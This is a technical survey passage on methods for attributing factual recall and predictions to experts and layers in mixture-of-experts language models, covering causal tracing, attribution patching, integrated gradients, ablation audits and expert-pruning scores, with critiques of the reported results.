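Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, froze the routing. They used prompts such as "Virginia State Route 33 is located in" and measured the lead of the correct answer, "Virginia", over a wrong one, "Milan". They corrupted a run by adding random noise to the vectors of the tokens that name the subject, leaving the prompt itself unchanged.

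For each model, they used 128 facts to choose a layer and an expert, then tested both on another 128. They first patched each layer's whole mixture-of-experts output at the last token. In the best layer, they then patched single experts by adding the difference between each expert's clean and noised contributions. They counted an expert's contribution as zero if it wasn't selected.

| | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Mixtral-8x7B |
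|---|---|---|
| Chosen layer | 44 | 19 |
| Lead restored by the whole layer | 0.901 | 0.457 |
| Chosen expert | 69 | 6 |
| Lead restored by the expert | 0.463 | 0.099 |
| Advantage over other experts active on the same prompt | +0.400 | −0.175 |
| Test facts on which the expert ran | 116 of 128 | 83 of 128 |

In Qwen3, expert 69 accounts for 51% of what its layer restores. But the noise lowered the lead by 5.70 points on average, and the whole layer restores only about 16% of that loss, so the expert restores about 8%. The correct answer never became the model's first choice. The expert's share stays near 8% at all four noise strengths that Lu and colleagues tried, even though the loss ranges from 1.26 to 6.00 points.

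There is good evidence that this expert differs from its neighbours. Its effect was 0.459 larger than that of the active expert with the most similar gate weight, and 0.188 larger with the two patches scaled to the same length. Patching in its contribution from a different fact had almost no effect (−0.032), so the patch carries something specific to each fact. Still, it restored more than every other active expert on only 53 of 115 facts. Its effect was above 1 point for headquarters, countries and places of work, but close to zero for genres and sporting positions. Each of these groups contains only five to seven facts, however.

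Layer 44 may be passing on a fact that earlier layers retrieved, like the neuron in the Nobel example, because it is late among Qwen3's 48 layers and the patch applies only to the last token. The search also considered only experts that ran on at least half of the first 128 facts, so it could not have found a rarely used expert that mattered greatly for a few facts.

In Mixtral, by contrast, the chosen expert ran on most facts but restored less than the other active expert. The two selected experts together restored 0.461 points, about as much as the whole layer. This was 0.303 more than randomly chosen pairs restored, but random pairs are a weak baseline because they can include experts that ran in neither the clean nor the noised run, which add nothing. The advantage was 0.176 over other pairs drawn only from experts that ran in at least one of the two runs.

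The use of noise is also a concern. When Zhang and Nanda tested factual recall in GPT-2 XL, noise gave peaks two to five times as high as swapping in another real subject. They suspect that noise puts the model into states that did not occur in training. In GPT-2-small, the heads that copy the correct name normally give it 58% of their attention. Swapping the names kept this pattern but reversed the names' roles, while noise split the attention between the two names, at 26% and 21%. Repeating the Qwen3 experiment with pairs of real prompts would show whether expert 69 still stands out.

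### The driver-experts study

Another approach is to perturb the router without using a second prompt. In *What Gets Activated*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) look for "driver experts", which change the output most when perturbed, and "domain experts", which the router selects often and confidently on one kind of text. They tested Mixtral-8x7B, DeepSeek-MoE-16B and Qwen1.5-MoE on emotion labelling, MMLU and GSM8K mathematics problems.

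To find drivers, they alter the router's scores z and compare the model's output distributions before and after:

z̃ = z + ε, effect of expert i = D(P‖Q_i),

where ε is a vector of length 1. The formula does not specify how ε depends on i. If ε adds the same amount to every score, the softmax is unchanged and the effect is zero. If it points in a random direction, the effect belongs to the layer's routing as a whole. The surrounding text refers to modifying the scores of expert i, so the likeliest reading is that they raise one expert's score by 1 at a time.

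Even on that reading, the measure captures sensitivity to a change in gate weight, not the effect of removing an expert. In the router with scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, which runs two experts and rescales their weights to sum to one, raising expert 1's score by 1 lifts its weight from 0.73 to 0.88. The same increase for expert 4 has no effect because the router still doesn't select it. Comparisons between layers are also doubtful, because a fixed shift of 1 can be large in one layer and negligible in another. *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) found that routers in different layers produce scores in very different ranges, and therefore scales its shifts by the scores' standard deviation.

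Hu and colleagues also report a "causal rate", the share of tokens routed to driver experts. They interpret it as how far driver experts dominate the model's decisions, but it measures only how often those experts are used. The rate is highest for DeepSeek-MoE, then Qwen, then Mixtral, which select six, four and two experts per token respectively. If a tenth of experts were drivers and the router chose at random, 47%, 34% and 19% of tokens would reach at least one driver. The ranking could therefore arise even if driver experts were equally influential in all three models.

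Their more direct test multiplies the chosen experts' scores by a factor below one, such as 0.8, before the softmax. The table gives accuracy in per cent:

| Test and model | Unaltered | Domain experts lowered | Driver experts lowered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Mixtral | 80.1 | 78.1 | 75.2 |
| GSM8K, DeepSeek-MoE | 84.6 | 81.3 | 75.8 |
| GSM8K, Qwen | 81.2 | 80.4 | 75.0 |
| MMLU, Mixtral | 63.2 | 63.0 | 62.5 |
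| MMLU, DeepSeek-MoE | 47.6 | 45.5 | 47.0 |
| MMLU, Qwen | 60.1 | 59.0 | 59.1 |
| Emotions, Mixtral | 51.4 | 44.1 | 43.1 |
| Emotions, DeepSeek-MoE | 60.8 | 55.3 | 51.5 |
| Emotions, Qwen | 61.3 | 54.2 | 50.3 |

Lowering the driver experts' weights does more damage than lowering the domain experts' weights on GSM8K and emotion labelling, but the reverse is true on MMLU in two of the three models. The reporting shows signs of errors. The paper's text swaps Mixtral's two emotion scores from the lowering test. When Hu and colleagues raised the weights instead, the GSM8K results for domain and driver experts were identical to four decimal places in all three models.

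Multiplication is also an unreliable way to lower a score. It reduces a score of 2 to 1.6 but raises a score of −2 to −1.6, so some of the "lowered" experts may have gained weight. Hu and colleagues did not lower randomly chosen experts for comparison, so the losses of 5 to 9 points on GSM8K could come partly from disturbing the routing, rather than from lowering those particular experts. *Seeing but Not Thinking* (2026), which raises the scores of selected experts, includes such a control by giving the same boost to an equal number of random experts in each layer.

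## Dividing an output into shares

Patching tests one module per run. Attribution methods divide a single output, such as the score for "Rome", among all the modules at once. Shapley values can also do this, but they take so many runs that researchers mostly use rules that need less computation. In the table, Y is the score to divide, z is a module's actual output, and z′ is its output under the baseline. As before, w is the fixed vector with which the model scores a token, and σ is the divisor in the final normalisation step.

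| Method | Score of a module | Baseline | Do the scores add up to the whole? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct decomposition | z · w / σ | Zero output, with later layers unchanged | Yes, to Y |
| Gradient times activation | z · ∂Y/∂z | Zero output | Only if Y is linear and the modules act in parallel |
| Integrated gradients | (z − z′) · average of ∂Y/∂z between z′ and z | The researcher's choice | Yes, to Y(z) − Y(z′), if all modules move together |
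| Attribution patching | (z′ − z) · ∂Y/∂z | Output on another prompt | Only if Y is linear and the modules act in parallel |

### Reading contributions off the residual stream

Direct decomposition works because the final residual stream is a sum. With e for the token's original vector, the score is

Y = (e · w + Σ z_i · w) / σ, summed over all modules i.

To divide one answer's lead over another, a researcher uses the difference between the two answers' scoring vectors as w.

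Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, applied this to Qwen3-4B, a dense model with 1,152 attention heads. Their prompts list sentences with made-up labels, such as "foo" for pleasant events and "bar" for unpleasant ones, and end with a sentence for the model to label. On average, the contributions summed to within 0.045 nats of the correct label's actual lead. The table also gives the change in each contribution when they flipped the sentence classes, which reversed the answer.

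| Part of the model | Contribution to the lead (nats) | Change after the flip |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, layers 21–29 | +0.14 | −0.36 |
| Attention, layers 30–35 | +0.66 | −1.12 |
| Late feed-forward layers | −0.11 | +0.25 |
| Everything else | −0.01 | −0.10 |
| Total | +0.68 | −1.33 |

No single head contributed more than 0.2 nats. Fourteen heads accounted for half of the change and 46 for 80%, so most of the change came from a small fraction of the heads, but none dominated.

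Shares that sum exactly to the output can still credit the wrong module. Direct decomposition credits the last module to write a piece of information, even if that module only passed it on. Heads in layers 21–29 look up the matching labels, and their direct contribution makes up 27% of the change. But when Gao and Gao patched the outputs of twenty such heads on a related set of prompts, those heads carried 60% of the effect. About a third of that reached the output directly, and the rest went through later layers.

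The method also works for single experts. In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) used a language model to describe what 30 experts in OLMoE do and to write prompts on which each expert should promote a particular word. In most cases, the expert was among its layer's top eight contributors to that word. But OLMoE runs only eight experts per token, so ranking in the top eight shows only that the router selected the expert, and ranking first would be much better evidence.

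### Contributions with opposite signs

Suppose modules A, B and C contribute +10, −9 and +1 to a score, for a total of 2. There are at least four ways to turn these numbers into shares:

| Rule | A (+10) | B (−9) | C (+1) | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | 500% | −450% | 50% | How large was each contribution relative to the final score? |
| Absolute values | 50% | 45% | 5% | How much of all the movement, up or down, came from each module? |
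| Positive part only | 91% | 0% | 9% | Which modules supported this answer? |
| Squares | 54.9% | 44.5% | 0.5% | Which modules made the largest contributions? |

Whether A dominates depends on the rule. It supplied nearly all the support for the answer, but only half of the total movement.

Signed shares add up correctly for groups. A and B together contributed +1, which is 50% of the total, and their shares also sum to 50% (500% − 450%). But signed shares become meaningless when the total is close to zero, and most concentration indices cannot handle negative shares.

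Absolute shares avoid both problems, but they depend on how finely the researcher divides the network. If A and B are two experts in the same layer, their absolute shares add up to 95% when the researcher counts them separately. If the researcher treats the layer as one module, its contribution is +1 and its share is 50%.

If shares are computed only from positive contributions, the modules that lowered the score need a separate set of shares. Squaring contributions gives one that is ten times as large a hundred times the weight. Squaring makes most sense for measuring variation across inputs, because the variances of independent contributions add up to the variance of their total.

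Absolute shares are usually the best default for a claim about dominance, as long as the researcher also reports the signed contributions and the total.

Contributions can also cancel across inputs, so Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, take absolute values before averaging.

### Modules that erase earlier outputs

In the example, B's −9 might be a response to A, as in self-repair. If B subtracts 90% of A's output, removing A lowers the score only from 2 to 1, even though direct decomposition gives A a contribution of +10. If B canceled A's output completely, the pair would have no net effect on the score but would still have nearly all of the absolute share.

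*An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (2023) describes a case like this in a small four-layer language model. Six of the eight attention heads in the third layer write in the opposite direction to one head in the first layer, together removing 90.7% of its output. After the third layer's attention, about 12% of the first-layer head's output remained in the residual stream. When the researchers stopped the six heads from reading that output, 91% remained, so most of the erasure was a response to the first-layer head.

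The early head's output may still affect the layers in between, which receive it before it is erased. Direct decomposition cannot show this, because it only measures what modules add to the final score.

### Gradients and saturation

Gradient times activation multiplies a module's output by the score's sensitivity to that output, including effects through later layers. In the erasure example, A's share is +1 because B cancels nine tenths of any change in A. B's share is still −9 and C's is +1, so the three shares add up to −7 instead of the score of 2.

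A more serious problem is saturation, where a function has levelled off and small changes no longer affect it. *Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) gives the example

F(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x)

at x = 2. As x increases from 0 to 1, F rises from 0 to 1, and then it stays at 1. A module that supplies x = 2 is essential, because without it F would be 0. But the gradient at x = 2 is zero, so gradient times activation gives the module no credit.

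*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced integrated gradients to solve this problem. The method averages the gradient along a straight line from the baseline to the actual value. In the example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so the average is 0.5. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives 1, which equals the change in F.

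The scores add up to the difference between the actual output and the baseline output, a property called completeness. *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (2020) points out that this follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. Completeness requires a smooth enough function and enough steps along the line to estimate the average well.

Completeness also settles how to divide credit between redundant or complementary modules. Suppose two modules each output 1, the final score is 1, and the baseline is zero:

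| How the score depends on the modules | Gradient times activation | Integrated gradients | Drop from removing one module |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either suffices: min(1, z₁ + z₂) | 0 each | 0.5 each | 0 |
| Each does half: (z₁ + z₂) / 2 | 0.5 each | 0.5 each | 0.5 |
| Both are needed: z₁ × z₂ | 1 each | 0.5 each | 1 |

Like the Shapley value, integrated gradients gives the same result in all three cases, so it cannot distinguish redundant modules from complementary ones.

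The amount to be divided is the change in F between the baseline and the actual value, so it depends on the choice of baseline. In the saturation example, a baseline of x = 1 makes that change zero, so the module's score is zero again. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a black image or an all-zero word vector as the baseline for a network's inputs. Modules inside a network have no equally natural baseline, and the options are the same as for ablation.

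### Estimating a swap from a gradient

Attribution patching estimates how a network's output would change if a researcher replaced one module's output with its output from another prompt. Nanda introduced it in *Attribution Patching* as a faster, linear approximation to activation patching. For a pair of prompts, it estimates the effect of every module with two forward passes and one backward pass, while activation patching takes a separate forward pass for each module. Kramár and colleagues calculate that a 1,024-token prompt in the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model involves 2.7 billion neuron activations, each of which would need its own forward pass if patched individually.

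The estimate is exact if the outcome changes in a straight line as the module's output moves from z to z′. Otherwise, with δ = z′ − z, the error is

true effect − estimate = ½ δᵀHδ + smaller terms,

where H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient itself changes. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured this error on 14 combinations of model and task. For the five attention heads with the largest true effects, the average error was between 7% and 69% of the range of true effects.

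Errors this large can change a ranking. One head in GPT-2 ranked seventh by its true effect but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimated the effect by a factor of 4.4. Estimates can also be too high. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) applied the method to connections between modules. The estimates were, on average, about twice as large as the exact effects and explained only 27% of the variation in them.

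Kramár and colleagues describe two ways the method misses important modules. One is saturated attention, where a head gives one token almost all its weight. A tiny change in that token's key then has no effect, although swapping the whole key might redirect the head. They address this by recomputing the attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for the rest of the network.

Gradient-based estimates can also fail when a module's direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. Suppose a module adds 10 points directly and lowers the score by 9 through later layers, for a true effect of +1. If the gradient overestimates the indirect part by 10%, the estimate is 10 − 9.9 = 0.1, a tenth of the true value. To reduce this risk, Kramár and colleagues block the gradient through one layer at a time and average the absolute values of the resulting estimates.

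Zhang and Wang instead estimate the second-derivative term and add it to the result. This lowered the error from 7.4% to 0.6% in the best case, but raised it from 22% to 47% in another, where the swap was too large for the approximation. The correction also seems hard to justify because it takes one forward and two backward passes for each head, while swapping that head's output gives the exact answer in one forward pass. Kramár and colleagues' approach is more practical, because they use attribution patching to choose the most promising modules and then patch those exactly.

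Some of the largest reported errors were on factual questions in the small model Pythia-410M, where attribution patching had an error of 69% and integrated gradients with ten steps only reduced it to 64%. Zhang and Wang applied integrated gradients to one head at a time, so the result must approach the exact effect of the swap as the number of steps grows. Either ten steps were far too few, or the estimates and the exact swaps did not measure quite the same quantity.

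### When the router can change its mind

Gradients don't measure the effect of changing which experts run. Suppose Y is 0 while the router selects expert 1 and jumps to 1 when the router switches to expert 2. The gradient is zero on both sides of the jump, so integrated gradients gives a total of 0 even though Y rose by 1.

*The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) found that completeness fails in mixture-of-experts models when the router selects experts again at each step along the line. In Qwen1.5-MoE and Mixtral, the gap between the sum of the scores and the whole was large and did not shrink steadily with more steps. Freezing the selection changed the gap substantially but did not close it in these models, although it nearly closed the gap in some other architectures. Freezing also means that the scores describe a different network, one that cannot switch experts.

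*Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients* (2026) keeps the normal routing and adds an estimate of how later layers will reselect their experts. The estimate made the predicted effects of replacing experts more accurate, and it can change which combinations of experts rank as most important.

### Selection counts and router gradients in Mixtral

Some researchers take the gradient with respect to the router instead of the experts' outputs. *Router Drift Control* (2026) derives what this measures when the selection is fixed and the gate weights sum to one. With s_j for expert j's router score and L for the loss,

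∂L/∂s_j = g_j (a_j − Σ g_e a_e), summed over the selected experts e,

where a_e is the expert's output multiplied by the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. For experts that the router did not select, the gradient is zero.

The formula compares an expert with the weighted average of the selected experts. If they all computed the same thing, every gradient would be zero, even if the model could not work without the layer. With two selected experts, the gradients are g₁g₂(a₁ − a₂) and g₁g₂(a₂ − a₁), which are equal in size. Mixtral runs two experts per token, so the absolute gradient on a single token cannot show which of them matters more.

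Siddiky (2026), in *Safety-Oriented Routing Analysis of Mixtral MoE Under Benign and Harmful Prompts*, compared selection counts with router gradients in Mixtral-8x7B, which has 256 experts across 32 layers. For each of 20 prompts, Siddiky counted how many experts, starting from the highest score, make up 80% of the total:

| Score | Ten harmless prompts | Ten harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Selection counts | 151.1 | 154.3 |
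| Absolute router gradients | 52.0 | 57.9 |

The gradients are much more concentrated than the selection counts, but the comparison overstates the difference between experts. Siddiky rescaled the selection counts so that every layer has the same total, but did not rescale the gradients this way. On the harmless prompts, the largest gradient in the last layer was about 90 times the largest in the first, so a few late layers account for much of the total.

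Comparing experts within a layer avoids this problem. The effective number of experts, out of eight, averaged 6.7 to 6.9 for selection counts, while for gradients it was roughly 4.5 to 5.9 in most of the network and about 3 in the last layer. Sensitivity to the router is therefore more concentrated than usage even within layers, though by less than the totals suggest.

### Gains in log-probability

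Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Knowledge Attribution in Mixture-of-Experts*, score an expert by how much its output improves the model's prediction at that point in the network:

gain = log p(u + gE) − log p(u).

Here u is the residual stream just before the expert's output is added, and p is the probability of the correct answer if the model stopped there. The baseline therefore includes everything that earlier modules have added. The gains of whole layers sum to the total rise in log-probability, because each layer starts where the previous one ended. Within a layer, the experts' gains generally don't sum to the layer's gain, because the formula adds each expert separately to the same u.

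The study compared three mixture-of-experts models with three dense ones on factual questions:

| Model | Layers | Total feed-forward gain | Gain per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-7B (dense) | 32 | 6.49 | 0.203 |
| Llama-7B (dense) | 32 | 5.16 | 0.161 |
| Mistral-7B (dense) | 32 | 6.74 | 0.211 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 24 | 7.36 | 0.307 |
| OLMoE | 16 | 4.98 | 0.311 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 32 | 6.79 | 0.212 |

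Li, Wang and colleagues conclude that mixture-of-experts models are more efficient per layer, by 37% in the preprint and 31% in the published version. But for the same total gain, a model with fewer layers has a higher gain per layer, and the two models with the highest values are the shallowest. Mixtral and Mistral both have 32 layers, and their gains per layer are almost identical. The table therefore provides little evidence that experts themselves make a layer more efficient.

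The score also favours late layers, as direct decomposition does. In Qwen1.5-MoE, the first 13 of 24 layers received only 6.1% of the total gain. Herbst and colleagues rely less on such readings from early layers because they are known to be noisy.

A separate experiment shows why dividing credit among experts can be misleading. With all its usual experts, Qwen1.5-MoE had the correct answer among its top ten predictions 85% of the time. This fell to 3% with only the shared experts and 0% with only the top routed expert, but was 82% with both. Reaching 82% requires both, so any split of that figure between them is a matter of convention.

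Li, Wang and colleagues also blocked the ten highest-scoring experts. On geographic questions, the mean reciprocal rank (the average of 1 divided by the correct answer's rank) fell by 43% in Qwen1.5-MoE and 76% in OLMoE. They attribute Qwen1.5-MoE's smaller drop to its greater depth and shared experts, but the two models differ in many other ways.

### Contributions to later routing

An expert can also affect a model by changing which experts run later. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Cross-Layer Contributions to Mixture-of-Experts Routing in LLMs*, measured this by applying direct decomposition to the router's scores. The score that an earlier module contributes to expert n is

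contribution = r_n · z / σ,

where r_n is the router's weight vector for expert n, and σ is now the divisor in the normalisation step before the router. Holding σ at its actual value makes the contributions add up to the router's full score.

Li, Zhang and colleagues measure a module's influence by the variance of its contributions across experts. The variance is zero if the module adds the same amount to every expert's score. Because variance is a squared measure, it emphasises large contributions. To see whether a module promotes or inhibits experts, they average its positive and negative contributions separately so the two do not cancel.

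In tests of OLMoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Mixtral-8x7B on short passages of web text, earlier mixture-of-experts layers usually affected routing more than attention layers did, except in the first few layers. In OLMoE, three experts stood out: expert 9 in layer 1, expert 30 in layer 2 and expert 14 in layer 4. The layer 2 expert's influence grew until the last layer, while the influence of the other two peaked around layer 6.

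To check the measure, they zeroed each layer 1 expert's contributions in turn and recorded how far the selected experts moved in the rankings of layers 5, 10 and 15. Expert 9 had by far the largest effect, and the others in its layer had little. A further ablation showed that expert 9 controls whether expert 14 in layer 4 becomes active, and that both must be present to have a strong effect on later routing. This dependence can't be seen from either expert's variance alone.

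Some of the influential experts are also Super Experts, which create massive activations at the first token. The main results exclude that token, so the overlap suggests that some Super Experts also do something important at later positions. But the two groups are not the same. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the Super Experts have neither the highest variance in their layers nor a lasting influence on routing.

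*RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) also treats expert selection as the outcome, but divides the credit among finer features of the residual stream. It estimates how removing each feature would affect whether the router selects a given expert. In GPT-OSS-20B, an expert's 20 most predictive features fell into about 11 unrelated groups on average, so no single subject explained when the expert ran.

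A large effect on routing does not prove a large effect on the model's answers. In their check, Li, Zhang and colleagues measured changes in the experts' rankings, but switching experts may barely change the loss if the new ones do similar work. High variance can also come from a module that adds the same pattern of scores on every token, which would bias the router towards certain experts without helping it distinguish between tokens.

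## Does usage predict influence in trained models?

The most direct test comes from Engmann and colleagues, who removed single experts at single tokens and checked whether common routing statistics had predicted the damage. They used OLMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which select 8 of 64, 4 of 60 and 6 of 64 routed experts per token. For every expert, they computed four statistics over a body of text:

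- the share of tokens on which the expert runs
- the size of its output
- its mean gate weight on the tokens where it runs
- the standard deviation of its output

### The causal audit

For each statistic, they tested five layers per model, which gives 60 combinations or "cells". In each cell they sampled 200 token positions from Wikipedia text and took the same steps at every position:

1. Rank the experts active on that token by the statistic.
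2. Set the highest-ranked expert's output to zero, leave everything else unchanged, and record the rise in loss at that token.
3. Put the expert back, and do the same with the lowest-ranked one.
4. Subtract the second rise from the first.

If the statistic predicts influence, the difference should be positive on average. The paper reports this average as Cohen's d, the mean difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences. If the differences followed a normal distribution, a d of 0.2 would mean that the higher-ranked expert mattered more at 58% of positions, compared with 50% by chance.

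A cell had to pass both a t-test at p < 0.0025 (0.05 divided by the 20 cells per model) and a Wilcoxon test, which uses ranks and so depends less on a few extreme tokens.

None of the 60 cells passed. The closest was the standard deviation of the output in Qwen1.5-MoE's last layer, with a d of 0.222. Its t-test gave p = 0.002, but its Wilcoxon test gave p = 0.036.

As a control, Engmann and colleagues ranked the active experts by the gate weight the router had given them on that same token. This predicted damage only in OLMoE's last layer, with a d of 0.231 and p = 0.0013 on the t-test. They take this as proof that the procedure can detect an effect. But the Wilcoxon test gave p = 0.019, which is above the control's threshold of 0.01. The rule that excluded the Qwen cell should have excluded this one too, and the two effects are almost the same size.

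The tests were also too insensitive to find small effects. With 200 positions, the 95% interval around each d is about ±0.14, and a true d of 0.1 would pass the t-test only about one time in twenty. Averages over many cells are more informative:

| Experts ranked by | Mean d, OLMoE | Mean d, Qwen1.5-MoE | Mean d, DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Mean d, all 15 cells | Positive cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
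| Usage | 0.010 | 0.000 | 0.085 | 0.032 | 10 of 15 |
| Output size | 0.054 | 0.064 | 0.077 | 0.065 | 14 of 15 |
| Mean gate weight when active | −0.021 | 0.039 | 0.008 | 0.009 | 8 of 15 |
| Standard deviation of output | 0.004 | 0.113 | 0.064 | 0.060 | 12 of 15 |
| Gate weight on this token (control) | 0.092 | 0.067 | 0.077 | 0.079 | 13 of 15 |

If the cells are independent, each average over 15 cells has a 95% interval of roughly ±0.036. The interval for usage then just includes zero, while the interval for output size excludes it. The paper describes the signs as inconsistent across layers, as expected if there were no effect. That description fits usage and mean gate weight, but output size was positive in 14 of 15 cells and did almost as well as the control. Six of the 60 cells had p < 0.05 before correction, compared with about three expected by chance, and all six were positive.

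An expert's output size probably predicts its effect slightly, and its usage hardly at all. The d of 0.065 for output size means that the higher-ranked expert has the larger effect at only about 53% of positions.

Engmann and colleagues used a single text corpus and three models with a lot of redundancy. They leave open whether the statistics would predict influence better in a model like Mixtral, which runs two of only eight experts.

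The audit would also probably have missed the most striking cases of influence. An expert that runs on one token in 1,000 has an 18% chance of appearing among 200 random positions. Super Experts act mainly at the first token and affect later ones through attention, but the audit records the loss only at the token where it removes the expert.

### From the layer's output to the prediction

The audit also measured how far each removal moved the layer's output. Setting expert i's output to zero takes g_i E_i out of the sum, so the distance is

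|y − y′| = g_i |E_i|,

the gate weight times the length of the expert's output. In OLMoE, this distance grew from 0.004 in the first layer to 0.170 in the last. In Qwen1.5-MoE, it grew from 0.011 to 0.440.

Gate weight and distance had a rank correlation of 0.56 to 0.74 across the 60 experts in each tested layer of Qwen1.5-MoE. The paper interprets this as the router tracking the size of each expert's contribution. But part of the correlation is automatic, because the distance contains the gate weight as a factor.

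The correlation between this distance and a measure of how much of the change reached the model's output scores was 0.08 in the first layer and 0.28 to 0.39 in the other four. In OLMoE, the correlation became strong only in the last layer. How much an expert adds to the residual stream is therefore only a rough guide to how much it changes the prediction.

### Removing most of a token's experts

Engmann and colleagues tested how redundant OLMoE's experts are by removing several at once, starting with those with the highest gate weight. The table gives the mean rise in loss, in nats, over 500 positions per layer, with layers numbered from 0 to 15.

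| Layer | 1 of 8 active experts removed | 2 removed | 4 removed | 7 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.009 | 0.013 | 0.019 | 0.028 |
| 1 | 0.018 | 0.031 | 0.051 | 0.068 |
| 7 | 0.009 | 0.016 | 0.022 | 0.020 |
| 8 | 0.015 | 0.028 | 0.054 | 0.070 |
| 9 | 0.029 | 0.060 | 0.073 | 0.083 |
| 15 | 0.082 | 0.155 | 0.290 | 0.431 |

Removing seven of the eight experts in the early and middle layers raised the loss by at most 0.083 nats on average, while removing just two in the last layer raised it by almost twice that much.

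Individual tokens differed widely from these averages. With seven experts removed, the median rise in loss was below 0.02 nats in every layer, even the last. But for the worst-affected 5% of tokens, the rise was at least 2.6 nats in the last layer, which cuts the probability of the correct token by a factor of 14 or more. In layer 9, it was at least 0.7 nats, enough to halve that probability.

Engmann and colleagues conclude from this that pruning, the permanent deletion of experts, works because almost any choice of experts in the early layers is nearly harmless. That goes too far, because the experiment changed one layer at one token, while pruning changes every layer at every token, and small losses can build up.

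He et al. ran a test closer to pruning in this respect. They kept all the experts of DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite but ran fewer per token in every layer. With five of the usual six, the model averaged 73.8% on seven sets of mathematics problems, and with only one it averaged 54.6%. Deleting random experts usually does far worse than deleting low-scoring ones, so the choice of experts matters too.

### Why total influence can still follow usage

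The audit compares experts running on the same token, so it tests whether usage predicts effect per use. An engineer who deletes an expert cares about total influence, which is roughly usage times effect per use.

Suppose expert A runs on 20% of tokens and expert B on 5%, and removing either raises the loss by 0.01 nats on the tokens where it runs. Usage does not predict effect per use, because the two effects are equal. But A's total influence is 0.0020 nats and B's is 0.0005, so usage ranks the experts correctly by total influence. Usage could therefore still be a fairly good guide to total influence despite the audit's null result.

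How good a guide depends on which of the two factors varies more between experts. If they are unrelated, and all effects are positive, the correlation between the logarithms of usage and total influence is

r = σ_u / √(σ_u² + σ_e²),

where σ_u is the standard deviation of log usage and σ_e that of log effect per use. If both vary equally, r is 0.71. If effect per use varies three times as much, r falls to 0.32. Load balancing lowers σ_u directly.

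The audit does not report σ_e, but pruning results provide indirect evidence, because engineers have tried deleting experts selected by usage and by other scores.

### Three pruning scores

Three scores are common in this work. With T_i for the set of tokens on which expert i runs, they are

frequency = |T_i|

EAN = Σ |E_i(x)|, summed over the tokens in T_i

REAP = (1/|T_i|) Σ g_i(x) |E_i(x)|, summed over the same tokens.

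Frequency is the same as usage. EAN (expert activation norm) is the total length of the expert's outputs, which equals usage times their average length. REAP measures size per use, which is also the average distance that the audit's removals moved the layer's output. None of the three measures the effect on the model's predictions.

They can rank the same experts differently. Suppose A runs often with small outputs and B runs rarely with large ones:

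| | Tokens | Output length | Gate weight | Frequency | EAN | REAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 1,000 | 1 | 0.1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.1 |
| Expert B | 50 | 10 | 0.2 | 50 | 500 | 2.0 |

Pruning by frequency or EAN would delete B, while pruning by REAP would delete A. Over the whole text, each expert adds a total gate-weighted length of 100.

In *Finding Fantastic Experts in MoEs*, Jaiswal, Wang and colleagues (2025) made the broadest comparison of such scores, trying 16 criteria on Mixtral-8x7B. Four criteria used the weights of the experts or the router, four used routing behaviour, four used the experts' outputs and four used gradients. For each criterion, they tested deleting the lowest-scoring experts and deleting the highest-scoring ones. In each round, they deleted one expert per layer, briefly retrained the model and recomputed the scores.

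Deleting the experts with the lowest EAN worked best. In the instruction-tuned Mixtral, deleting half the experts this way raised perplexity on web text from 7.82 to 9.99, while deleting half at random raised it to 13.71. The best of the four routing criteria, ahead of frequency, was a rule that finds the two experts sharing the most input tokens and deletes the less used one. It raised perplexity to 10.43.

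Counting does better in a separate comparison. Jaiswal and colleagues report that deleting half the experts by EAN lowered accuracy by 13.05 points, compared with 13.78 for an earlier method based on counting selections and 20.46 for random deletion. Counting thus achieved about 90% of EAN's improvement over random deletion. However, the figure for counting comes from that method's original paper, so the test conditions may differ.

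### Frequency against output size

Lasby and colleagues compared all three measures in larger and newer models, without retraining. The table shows average test scores, in per cent, after deleting half the experts. For these results, they computed the three measures on code for the coding and multiple-choice tests, and on mathematical text for the mathematics tests.

| Model and tests | Intact | Frequency | EAN | REAP |
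|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, coding | 55.8 | 45.2 | 53.0 | 54.1 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, coding | 58.0 | 30.8 | 48.7 | 51.5 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B, coding | 63.6 | 1.0 | 58.0 | 61.9 |
| Kimi-K2, coding | 63.1 | 5.6 | 48.7 | 62.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, mathematics | 88.7 | 86.5 | 86.4 | 85.7 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, mathematics | 88.2 | 61.3 | 80.9 | 85.7 |
| ERNIE-4.5-21B, multiple choice | 72.1 | 56.6 | 58.9 | 57.6 |
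| Mixtral-8x7B, multiple choice | 73.6 | 64.9 | 67.4 | 67.3 |

In the two largest models, pruning by frequency almost destroyed the ability to write code, while pruning by REAP lowered coding scores by less than two points. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, pruning by frequency did slightly better than the other methods on mathematics.

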